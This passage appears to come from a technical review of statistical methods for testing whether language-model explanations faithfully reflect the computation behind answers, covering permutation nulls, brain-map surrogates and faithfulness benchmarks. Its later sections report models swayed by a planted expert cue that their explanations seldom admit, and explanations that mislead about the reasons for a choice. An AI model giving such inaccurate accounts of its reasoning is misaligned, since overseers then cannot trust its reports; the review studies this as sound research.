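- Shifting all positions by the same amount, with the end wrapping round to the beginning, produces it in 2 of the 20 possible shifts, counting the original position.
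- Explanation maps from other questions produce it every time, provided the experimenter lines up the edited tokens and those maps also have the early effects.
- Maps for other text after the same prompt also produce it every time, if that text depends on the edited token in the same way.

The same cosine is therefore overwhelming evidence of similarity when tested against the first null but no evidence when tested against the last two, because each null preserves different features of the map.

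| Null | What it preserves | What a score above it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cells | The values in the map | The large effects coincide more often than if their locations were arbitrary |
| Shuffled positions | Each token's effects across layers | The same tokens matter in both maps, perhaps because of the edit |
| Shifted positions | The order of the tokens as well | The same, allowing for similar effects at neighbouring tokens |
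| Another question's explanation | Whatever this model's explanation maps have in common | The explanation matches its own answer better than other explanations do |
| Other text after the same prompt | The prompt, the edit and the fixed cells | The explanation matches the answer better than other text does |

Pairing each answer with another question's explanation gives a null that takes little extra computation, because the experimenter has already computed the maps. This works best for questions built from one template, because otherwise questions can differ in length and in where the edit falls. If the edited tokens don't line up, the null scores will be too low, and similarity caused by the shared edit will look like evidence that the explanation matches the answer.

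This null also tests whether the match is specific to the question, not whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose a model always picks the last option and always says so in its explanation. Every explanation is faithful, but swapping explanations between questions might not change the scores. If every raw score and every shuffled score is 1, the calibrated score is undefined (0/0).

Using other text after the same prompt as the baseline tests faithfulness most directly, because it changes only what the model is explaining or describing. The text needs to depend on the question, though. A sentence about the weather may not, in which case even the edited token's embedding has no effect and the cosine is undefined. A restatement of the question, such as "The question asks where the Eiffel Tower is", would depend on the edited token without giving a reason. Replacing the true cause with a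 false one would be a stricter control, but it only works when the experimenter knows the true cause.

This null takes a lot of compute. A test at the 5% level on a single question needs at least 19 control texts, or 22,800 extra patched runs for maps with 40 positions and 30 layers. For a whole dataset, one control text per question may be enough. Under the null hypothesis, the explanation's map should be closer to the answer's map than the control's is on about half the questions. With 100 questions, it would have to be closer on at least 59 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

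### Exchangeability and neighbouring cells

A permutation test is valid only if the items it shuffles are exchangeable, meaning that when there is no real relationship, every pairing of the items is as likely as the observed one. Individual cells of an effect map are not exchangeable, because neighbouring layers usually have similar effects. This makes a real map smooth across layers, and shuffling its cells removes that smoothness.

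Chance correlations between smooth maps are more spread out because neighbouring cells are alike, which reduces the number of independent comparisons. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, give the variance of the correlation between two unrelated maps as 1/N, where N is the number of independent cells.

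For example, two unrelated maps with 1,200 independent cells would have a correlation above about 0.05 only 5% of the time. If the maps are so smooth that they have the equivalent of only 30 independent cells, that threshold rises to 0.30. A correlation of 0.20 could then easily arise by chance, but it would be highly significant in a test that shuffled cells.

Brain imaging provides evidence of how large this error can be. Brain maps record a property such as thickness or activity at each location on the brain's surface, and nearby locations tend to have similar values. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a benchmark for brain-mapping software, puts the effective number of independent values at roughly 10, whether the map has 70 regions or 400. Shuffling the regions independently gave false positives 60–70% of the time in tests where the rate should be 5%. Effect maps may be more or less smooth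 than brain maps, so the size of the error could differ, but its direction should be the same.

Token positions aren't fully exchangeable either, because words in the same phrase may have related effects and the edited token has a special role. One remedy is a restricted shuffle, which moves only interchangeable items. In the 20-position example, the experimenter could hold the edited token in place and shuffle the other 19 positions. Every shuffled score would then be at least 0.5, so a match at the edited token would no longer count as evidence.

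Questions are exchangeable if the experimenter sampled them independently, but many datasets contain groups. Gröger and colleagues recommend keeping these groups intact, for instance by shuffling only within them. Suppose half the questions are about cities and half about animals. Shuffling across the whole set could produce a significant result just because explanations about cities resemble answers about cities. Shuffling within each half tests whether an explanation matches its own question.

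Control texts have to be exchangeable with explanations too. Averaging over more words tends to make a longer text's map less noisy, which raises its cosine, so a fair control should be about as long as the explanation. It should also be about as probable under the model, because a patch changes probabilities most for words whose probability is in the middle of the range.

### Surrogate maps from brain imaging

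For years, neuroscientists have built nulls that preserve smoothness by generating surrogate maps, artificial maps that are as smooth as the real one but have their features in different places. The most popular method is the spin test. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* (Bazinet, Liu and Misic, 2025) describes it as projecting the brain's folded surface onto a sphere, rotating the sphere by a random angle and projecting the values back. Neighbouring values stay roughly together but now lie over different parts of the brain.

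Another method, BrainSMASH, shuffles the map, then smooths and rescales it until the differences between values at different locations grow with distance as they did in the original. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* adds a final step that replaces the values in the resulting surrogate map with those of the original, so both maps contain the same values in different arrangements.

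Koussis and colleagues introduced a third method, eigenstrapping, which represents a map as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and randomly rotates patterns of similar wavelength among themselves. They liken the spin test to cyclically shifting a time series, and eigenstrapping to randomising the phases of the waves that make up the series.

Markello and Misic (2021) compared ten null models for brain maps and found that simple shuffling consistently gave too many false positives. The models that preserved spatial structure gave fewer, but their false positive rates were still inflated.

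Bazinet and colleagues traced part of the spin test's problem to the projection, which distorts distances. For simulated maps that were smooth on a sphere, the false positive rate was the intended 5%. For maps that were smooth on the folded surface, it rose as the maps became smoother. The errors were related to a change in Moran's I, which measures how alike neighbours are. After standardising the values,

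I = Σ w(i, j) × z(i) × z(j) / Σ w(i, j)

Here z(i) is the value at location i, and the weight w(i, j) is larger for closer locations. If only adjacent layers count as neighbours, a token with effects of 3, 3, 1 and 1 in four successive layers has an I of 0.33. Rearranging the same effects as 3, 1, 3 and 1 gives an I of −1.

On the folded surface, spinning changed Moran's I by only 0.03 on average, yet maps with larger changes had higher false positive rates (correlation 0.76). Discarding the 77.5% of rotations that distorted distances most lowered the false positive rate to about 5%. But the remaining surrogates may resemble the original map too closely, which would make real relationships harder to detect.

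An effect map isn't a sphere, so the methods need adapting. Shifting tokens cyclically puts the last token next to the first, which may do little harm, but doing the same with layers puts the final layer next to the embeddings, which makes no sense. In brain maps, the spin test can rotate an area with no data into the middle of the map. The fixed zeros in an effect map would cause the same problem, so it would be best to remove them before shifting the map.

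Surrogates made from waves also tend to have bell-shaped distributions of values, while an effect map may have a few large cells and many near zero. Koussis and colleagues offer an optional step that restores the original distribution, and effect maps would probably need it.

A null that suits one statistic may not suit another. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes*, which tests whether brain maps are related to sets of genes, found that the spin test gave inflated results with several statistics, including the mean square and the mean absolute value. In the worst cases, a random brain map appeared related to every simulated gene set. Before using a null with a new statistic, an experimenter should test the two together on unrelated maps and check that about 5% of the results are significant.

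Brain researchers now have standard tools for these tests. *neuromaps*, a software package for comparing brain maps, includes nine null models and uses one by default in its main comparison workflows. Software for comparing effect maps could easily have a similar default.

Tests with different null hypotheses can give different results without any of them being wrong. *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that common tests of brain maps differ in this way. The spin test moves locations in maps averaged over many people, while the SPICE test keeps the locations and pairs one person's first map with another person's second map.

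Each person's map can be split into four parts: a pattern common to everyone, the person's overall level, a pattern that people express to different degrees, and leftover variation. Two kinds of map could have similar common patterns even if a person's departures from one pattern don't predict that person's departures from the other. The spin test could then find a relationship where SPICE finds none.

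A null that shifts positions in an effect map resembles the spin test, while one that uses explanations from other questions resembles SPICE. If an edit produces the same pattern in every map, the position-shifting test can be significant when the test using other questions is not. Surrogate maps that preserve smoothness don't solve this problem, because they still move the edited token's effects, which makes the original alignment look meaningful.

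### Reliability ceilings from repeated explanations

Noise lowers similarity, so the highest score an explanation can reach may be well below 1. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by repeating the measurement. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, applied this idea to language and vision models, using several human captions for each image or video. Each caption omits some details, so a language model's representation of the caption is a noisy measurement of its representation of the scene.

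In Kutlu's model, the observed CKA is the product of three numbers:

observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the text side × reliability of the image side

The corrected value is what CKA would approach if the experimenter averaged over more and more captions. Reliability is 1 if repeated observations of a scene always give the same representation, and lower if they differ.

The correction changed the order of the models. With single captions of video clips, MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, scored 0.097 higher than the best of three models with about 7 billion parameters. But MiniLM was more consistent across captions, with a reliability of 0.58 compared with 0.35 for Pythia-6.9B. After correction, Pythia scored 0.546 and MiniLM scored 0.516.

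Kutlu tested the method by using two captions per clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions. The mean error was at most 0.004. An earlier test on still images had small average errors but failed the criterion Kutlu had set in advance, because the results were too uncertain.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for CaF. Suppose each explanation map is the sum of a part that all explanations of an answer share and a part specific to one text. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to the answer map, then

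ceiling = √(similarity of repeated answer maps × similarity of repeated explanation maps)

When the edit and token replacement are fixed, recomputing the answer map gives the same result, so the first term is 1. If maps of repeated explanations have a cosine of 0.49 with one another, the ceiling is 0.70. Averaging the maps of four explanations would raise their reliability to 0.79 and the ceiling to 0.89.

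Dividing each model's CaF score by its noise ceiling, the square root of its reliability, could test whether noise explains the lower scores of base models. For example, a base model might have a CaF of 0.20 and a reliability of 0.25, while its chat version has a CaF of 0.32 and a reliability of 0.64. Their ceilings are 0.50 and 0.80, so both models score 40% of their ceiling, and noise could account for the entire difference.

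One problem with carrying the method over is that the differences between explanations aren't only noise. Captions of one scene all describe that scene, but a model may give a true reason in one explanation and a false one in the next. Averaging would blend the two. To estimate the noise in the map of a single explanation, an experimenter could paraphrase it so that the reason stays the same, or repeat the measurement with different replacement tokens.

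The other problem is that the maps being compared share an edit. Kutlu warns that giving two language models the same caption inflates their similarity, because both respond to its peculiarities, and so compares them on different captions. Repeated explanation maps made with the same edit will also look too reliable, which sets the ceiling too high. Sharing the edit raises the raw CaF as well, so it's hard to say whether the ratio will be too high or too low. Using different edits for the two maps in each comparison would reduce both errors.

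### Correcting for several statistics

Trying several statistics and reporting the most impressive one raises the chance of a false positive. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. Statistics computed on the same maps are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but finding out how much lower requires measuring it.

The correction that Gröger and colleagues use for layer pairs also works here, because the summary can be any function of the data. The raw scores need to be on a common scale first, or a statistic with a high baseline, such as CKA on short prompts, would usually have the highest score. The experimenter can convert each score to a p-value, using the same set of shuffles for every statistic, and take the lowest p-value as the summary.

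Suppose the p-values are 0.03 for cosine, 0.08 for top-k overlap and 0.20 for Spearman correlation. The experimenter treats each of 500 shuffles as if it were the real data and finds its lowest p-value across the three statistics. If that value is 0.03 or less in 35 of the shuffles, the corrected p-value is (35 + 1) / (500 + 1) ≈ 0.07, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. The same correction can cover other choices, such as k, the amount of blur or the output measure, if the experimenter tries all the same options on every shuffle.

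Testing many models creates a further multiple-comparisons problem. Gröger et al. and You et al. both corrected for this across their 204 model pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

These corrections don't help if every result is significant but the statistics rank the models differently. Rejecting the null hypothesis of no relationship for two models doesn't show which one has the stronger relationship. To compare them, the experimenter needs the uncertainty of the difference between the two models. Kutlu estimated this by repeatedly resampling the scenes, using the same resamples for every model.

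Choosing the statistic in advance removes the temptation to pick the one that gives the preferred ranking. Kutlu fixed the hypotheses, tolerances and decision rules before the main experiments, and used 800 images that played no part in the tests to choose the layers. Kutlu stored the plans locally instead of in a public registry, so outsiders have to rely on the released files. Researchers comparing effect maps could likewise choose their statistic and null on one set of questions and report results on another.

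## Tests where the faithful explanation or the true cause is known

A low p-value can show that an answer map and an explanation map are more similar than chance would produce, but not that the explanation is faithful. To test whether a score tracks faithfulness, researchers need cases where they already know whether the explanation is faithful. The two main ways to create such cases are to edit the facts a model relies on, then write one explanation that fits the edit and one that doesn't, and to plant a cause in the prompt and measure how much it changes the answer.

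### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is how often a faithfulness measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced it in 2022 for maps of word importance, using random numbers as the unfaithful explanation. Random text wouldn't work as a written explanation, so *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits the model instead.

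For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of a model the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the fact that Rihanna is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. Over many such pairs,

diagnosticity = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

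A win is a pair in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score. Random scoring gives 0.50 on average.

The main experiments use in-context editing, which adds the new fact to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The explanations are synthetic, because models don't always mention the edited fact when they write their own. The tasks are fact-checking, analogies between cities and countries, counting the objects in a category, and questions that need several steps of reasoning.

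The table gives results for two measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP is the cosine between the inputs' contributions to the answer and to the explanation, and its results here are for explanations that follow the answer. Filler Tokens, the best measure overall, replaces reasoning written before the answer with dots and records how far the answer's probability falls.

| Task | CC-SHAP, Qwen | CC-SHAP, Gemma | Filler Tokens, Qwen | Filler Tokens, Gemma |
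|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.828 | 0.893 |
| Analogy | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.561 | 0.810 |
| Object counting | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.630 | 0.843 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.438 | 0.658 | 0.682 | 0.585 |

Outside the analogy task, CC-SHAP mostly scores close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The clearest exception is its score of 0.658 for Gemma on multi-step reasoning. That task has only 200 pairs, so the standard error of a guessing score is about 0.035. The Gemma score is still well above chance, but the 0.438 for Qwen is not clearly below it.

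### The analogy task

Zaman and Srivastava say the analogy scores "should be considered unreliable", even though they look dramatic. They checked the edits by testing whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but it did so in less than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities.

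Failed edits may not fully explain the drop in Qwen's CC-SHAP score. A second editing method, MEMIT, which changes the model's weights, produced more reliable edits on the analogy task, but the score fell further, to 0.130.

The wording of the explanations could be responsible. One explanation in each pair has the form "The capital of France is Paris, as the capital of Greece is Athens", and the other has the form "Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece". The city fact holds in both edited models, so only one of the models can serve as the test case, and the faithful explanation has the same form every time. If CC-SHAP tends to be higher for one form regardless of the model's reasoning, its diagnosticity will be well above or well below 0.50. This problem should be much smaller in the fact-checking task, where both explanations have the same form and differ only in a detail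 such as the occupation.

The check on the edits also suggests that a measure can have a high diagnosticity without responding to the model's reasoning. On fact-checking, a measure that reported only the probability of the explanation's text would have a diagnosticity near 1, higher than any of the faithfulness measures. Any similarity statistic tested this way should therefore beat text probability, or at least succeed on pairs where the two texts are about equally probable.

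Results can also change when the model writes the explanations itself. Zaman and Srivastava found no significant overall difference between synthetic and model-written explanations, but on fact-checking with Qwen, the score for Filler Tokens fell from 0.828 with synthetic explanations to 0.485 with model-written ones, while the score for CC-SHAP hardly changed (0.554 and 0.562).

### Thresholds create ties

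Filler Tokens was originally a yes-or-no test, in which an explanation is unfaithful if replacing it with dots leaves the answer unchanged. Zaman and Srivastava compared this type of binary score with a continuous one, the size of the fall in probability, for Filler Tokens and three related tests. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Adding Mistakes inserts an error, and Paraphrasing rewords the text, which should not change the answer if the explanation is faithful. The table shows the tests' diagnosticity on Qwen, with the binary score to the left of each arrow and the continuous score to the right.

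| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.500 → 0.828 | 0.500 → 0.561 | 0.444 → 0.630 | 0.495 → 0.682 |
| Early Answering | 0.496 → 0.756 | 0.501 → 0.534 | 0.488 → 0.566 | 0.488 → 0.468 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 → 0.534 | 0.530 → 0.590 | 0.517 → 0.614 | 0.485 → 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.571 → 0.556 | 0.501 → 0.535 | 0.531 → 0.425 | 0.510 → 0.448 |

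The continuous score does better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and in the best case it makes an otherwise useless test good.

The binary scores are near 0.50 because most pairs are ties. Suppose replacing the faithful explanation with dots lowers the probability of "No" from 0.96 to 0.60, while replacing the unfaithful one lowers it only to 0.90. The answer is still "No" both times, so the binary test scores the pair as a tie, even though the probability fell by 0.36 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. An earlier draft of Zaman and Srivastava's paper gave no credit for ties, and the binary Filler Tokens test scored 0.008 on fact-checking in that draft. If the underlying scores were the same in both versions, about 98% of the pairs were ties.

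A cut-off on a map similarity score would cause the same problem. If researchers called every explanation with a CaF above 0.30 faithful, a pair with scores of 0.35 and 0.80 would tie, and so would a pair with scores of 0.05 and 0.25. Calibration can also create ties, because it sets every score below the critical value to zero.

Zaman and Srivastava report that using the signed change in probability, instead of its absolute size, significantly affects their results. They prefer the signed change because a rise in the answer's probability after the explanation is damaged is not evidence of faithfulness. This choice may be why Gemma's Filler Tokens score on fact-checking rose from 0.280 in the draft to 0.893 in the published paper.

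### Planting a cue

Eftekharizadeh took the other approach and planted a known cause. Each multiple-choice question, taken from BIG-Bench Hard, had one sentence added that named a wrong option, such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (B)". After the model answered, a second prompt asked why it chose its answer.

Across 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate of choosing the named wrong option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B, from a baseline near 22%. The explanations attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases. The detector seems to have missed few mentions, since a much broader search of 8,464 explanations, with the candidates read by hand, found only eight that it had missed. Seven of these eight explanations had hit the 48-token limit just before naming the expert, so longer explanations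 might mention the cue somewhat more often.

An explanation that omits the cue isn't necessarily unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that calling reasoning unfaithful because it omits a planted hint confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since a short text can't report everything that influenced an answer. The omission also doesn't show whether the cue influenced the explanation. The model might ignore the cue while explaining, or the cue might shape the explanation without being mentioned.

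### The same effect from a different cue

In one experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied the states of model components that mattered for the answer into the computation that produces the explanation, and measured the effect with a readout based on the model's next-token probabilities. States from a run with the original cue moved the readout by 0.194, and states from a run whose cue named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that the explanation reuses what drove the answer.

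So nearly all of the effect was generic, meaning it didn't depend on which option the cue named. In a version with a neutral sentence of the same length as a further control, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017 (confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022). States from a run whose cue named a nonexistent option had an effect about ten times as large as the real one.

An earlier version of the experiment deleted the cue from the comparison prompt. This shifted every later token, so the copied states no longer lined up with the states they replaced. The misalignment alone produced an effect of the size expected from a real effect. Effect maps made with replacements that differ in length from the original text would have the same problem.

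In a second experiment, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the model's hidden states that encodes which option the cue names. Such directions were easy to find, and they predicted the differences between states under different cues with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 on questions not used to fit them. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the part of a state that lay along the direction or replaced it with its value under a different cue. The results are scaled so that 1 is the effect of changing the cue in the prompt itself.

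- In Qwen3-1.7B, neither intervention had a detectable effect.
- In Qwen3-8B, replacement had a detectable effect of only about 0.0001.
- In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study.

In all three repetitions, the Llama effect was larger than the effect of a random direction with typical geometry. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction with the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option each cue named. Erasing this direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the Llama effect. The result therefore failed the rule fixed beforehand, which required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%.

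The scrambled direction isn't a perfect control, because the two directions differed in more than the cue's identity. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared. The edits were similar in size, though, so a larger edit can't explain why the scrambled direction did so well.

### The model that passed

In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the state's value along the direction met the criterion, but erasing it did not. Replacement had an effect of 0.00047 (confidence interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), and this effect exceeded both controls in every repetition.

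Replacement along the cue direction changed the state roughly three times as much as replacement along the scrambled control direction, and about twelve times as much as along the random control direction. The larger effect could simply come from the larger edit. Erasing changed the state by similar amounts for all three directions, and erasing the cue direction had no clear effect. Eftekharizadeh counts the result as a pass because the rule was fixed in advance, but does not treat it as clean evidence that the cue influenced the explanation.

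Results from the same model also show why it helps to test a choice on fresh questions. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the 298 questions used to choose the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the larger test set, the estimated effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

Eftekharizadeh takes the failures to mean that influence is "not established" for the states, positions and edits tested, and other routes from the cue to the explanation remain possible. The edits changed a single direction at a single position, at a layer chosen because the cue was easiest to decode there. The prompt also assigned the cued option as the answer in every case, even when the model had resisted the cue. A planted cue may be easier to trace than a bias the model learned in training, or may work differently.

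The comparison is also ambiguous. The answer under discussion is always the option named by the original cue, so changing the cue to another option changes both which option the cue names and whether the expert agrees with the answer. An effect on the explanation could come from either change.

### Shared location and shared content

These results don't refute CaF, because it never moves states from the answer's computation into the explanation's. The states it restores differ from the altered ones only because of the edit, so if restoring one changes the explanation's probability, something about the edit matters to the explanation. This is stronger evidence than the 0.194 alone, since inserting a state from another computation could produce that value for almost any reason.

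But an effect map doesn't record what that something is. Suppose the state at the cue's option letter strongly affects the answer because it carries the letter B, which the model then chooses, and the explanation is "The premises clearly support this option". The same state might make "clearly" more probable because it indicates that an expert agrees with the answer. Both maps then have a large value in the same cell, although the explanation gives a false reason and the two computations use different information from the state.

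Changing the similarity statistic can't fix this, because cosine, Spearman correlation, earth mover's distance and CKA all take the same two tables of effect sizes as input, and the tables don't contain the information that would separate the cases. If every statistic had a diagnosticity near 0.50 on patching maps, the reason might be that the maps lack the necessary information rather than that researchers haven't found the right formula.

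The controls from the planted-cue study suggest a way to add some of that information. An experimenter could patch each cell twice, once with states from the original cue and once with states from a cue naming a third option, and keep only the difference:

specific effect = effect with the original cue's state − effect with the other cue's state

If a cell has effects of 0.194 and 0.189, its specific effect is the difference, 0.005. Comparing maps of specific effects would remove the influence that any cue of this kind would have. This would not solve the "clearly" example, because only the original cue agrees with the answer. To separate the cue's identity from its agreement with the answer, the experimenter would need more prompts that vary the two independently.

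### How well cosine has done against known reports

Atkinson and colleagues ran the closest test of map similarity against known faithfulness. Models that accurately reported their hidden preferences had a higher average cosine than models that didn't. The published spread and confidence interval imply that, if the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate model would have a higher cosine than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. This is a respectable result, but the test compares different models rather than two explanations from the same model.

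The relationship was much weaker within a single model. Atkinson and colleagues took one model trained to make choices as many different characters, and measured both the cosine and the accuracy of its reports for 100 of them. The correlation between the two was 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). By the formula that links Pearson and Kendall correlations for normal distributions, the character with the higher cosine would also have the more accurate reports in about 56% of pairs, which is only slightly better than CC-SHAP on fact-checking.

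Most users of a faithfulness score want to know which of a model's explanations to trust, and the within-model result addresses that question more directly. However, the model's reports were poor on average, which may have limited the correlation, and the comparison used weights instead of layers and token positions.

### Using the benchmark to rank statistics

No published study appears to have computed several similarity statistics on the same set of answer and explanation maps and checked each against known faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava tested CC-SHAP but not CaF. Eftekharizadeh discusses CaF as the closest earlier method but doesn't compute it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, applies two statistics to patching effects, but it compares exact patching with a faster approximation, not an answer with an explanation.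 In one model, the Pearson correlation was 0.946 and the Spearman correlation was 0.972.

The knowledge-editing benchmark requires a measure that can score text the model didn't write. CaF would meet this requirement because an experimenter can compute an explanation map for any text. The benchmark also requires a score for each explanation, which rules out the version of CKA that pools all questions into one table.

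The original pairs of edits would not work for making the maps, however. Replacing "researcher" with "lawyer" leaves the answer at "No", so restoring a state would hardly affect it and the answer map would be almost empty. The altered run would need a fact that changes the answer, such as "Rihanna is a singer". The procedure could then be:

1. Put "Rihanna is a researcher" in the prompt and confirm that the model answers "No".
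2. Replace "researcher" with "singer" and confirm that the answer becomes "Yes".
3. Restore the original states one at a time, and record the effects on "No", on the faithful explanation and on the unfaithful one that mentions a lawyer.
4. Compute every similarity statistic between the answer map and each explanation map.
5. Count how often each statistic favours the faithful explanation, with ties worth half.

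With 40 positions and 30 layers, the three maps take 3,600 patched runs per question. Adding another statistic afterwards costs almost nothing.

In an invented example, restoring the edited word's state in an early layer raises the answer's probability by 0.80. In the faithful explanation, "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer", it raises the probability of "researcher" by 0.60 and of "singer" by 0.12, an average of 0.12 over the six words. In the unfaithful explanation, it raises the probability of "singer" by 0.12 and has no effect on "lawyer", so the average is 0.02. Restoring the state at the last word in a late layer has half of each effect.

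| State | Answer map | Faithful text | Unfaithful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited word, early layer | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Last word, late layer | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Both explanation maps are scaled-down copies of the answer map. Cosine, the rank correlations and CKA ignore overall scale, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. Euclidean distance can, because the faithful explanation's map is closer to the answer map (0.76, compared with 0.87). Both texts have six words, so the usual objection to raw distance, that averaging over more words shrinks a map, doesn't apply here. A statistic that works poorly for comparing different questions could therefore do well on matched pairs.

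That success might be weak evidence, because the word "researcher" is in the prompt and its large effect could come from the model copying a recent word, whatever the answer depended on. Text probability already picks the right explanation in nearly every fact-checking pair, perhaps for the same reason. Editing the weights with MEMIT would avoid the copying, but the prompt would then contain no edited fact to replace, so the experimenter would have to alter something else, such as the name.

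The experimenter should also compare statistics on the same pairs, since they will give the same result on most of them. Suppose cosine is right on 65% of 1,000 pairs and Spearman correlation on 60%, and exactly one of the two is right on 200 pairs. Cosine is then right on 125 of those 200 and Spearman on 75, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. With only 200 pairs in total and the same percentages, the split would be 25 to 15, which is not statistically significant.

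### Using planted cues and outside predictions

The planted-cue design could test the statistics on a harder distinction, between an explanation that gives the cue as the reason for the answer and one that only mentions it. On questions where the cue measurably changed the answer, the experimenter would supply one explanation of each kind, such as "I chose (B) because a domain expert recommended it" and "A domain expert recommended (B), but I chose it because it follows from the premises". Both repeat words from the cue, so a statistic that scored the first higher would be detecting more than a mention of the expert. The experimenter would still have to match the texts for length and probability.

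Both designs rely on explanations that somebody has supplied. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a way to judge the ones models write themselves. They give a second model a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

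gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, gains ranged from 11 to 37%. But 5 to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models predicted the wrong answer after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 explained one choice in a moral dilemma by a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to act when the genders of the people involved were swapped.

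Some of the models, including the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, have public weights, so researchers could make effect maps for their explanations and check which statistic scores the misleading ones lower. The paired questions differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and sex, so many could also supply natural replacements for the altered run. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more useful for prediction than those written by other models that gave the same answer. The other models' explanations could serve as control texts, because they address the same question and support the same answer but come from a different model's computation.

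An explanation could help an observer predict a model's answers by describing a pattern in the model's behaviour, even if it is not faithful to the internal process that produces those answers. If a similarity statistic disagreed with the predictions, either could be the wrong guide to faithfulness.
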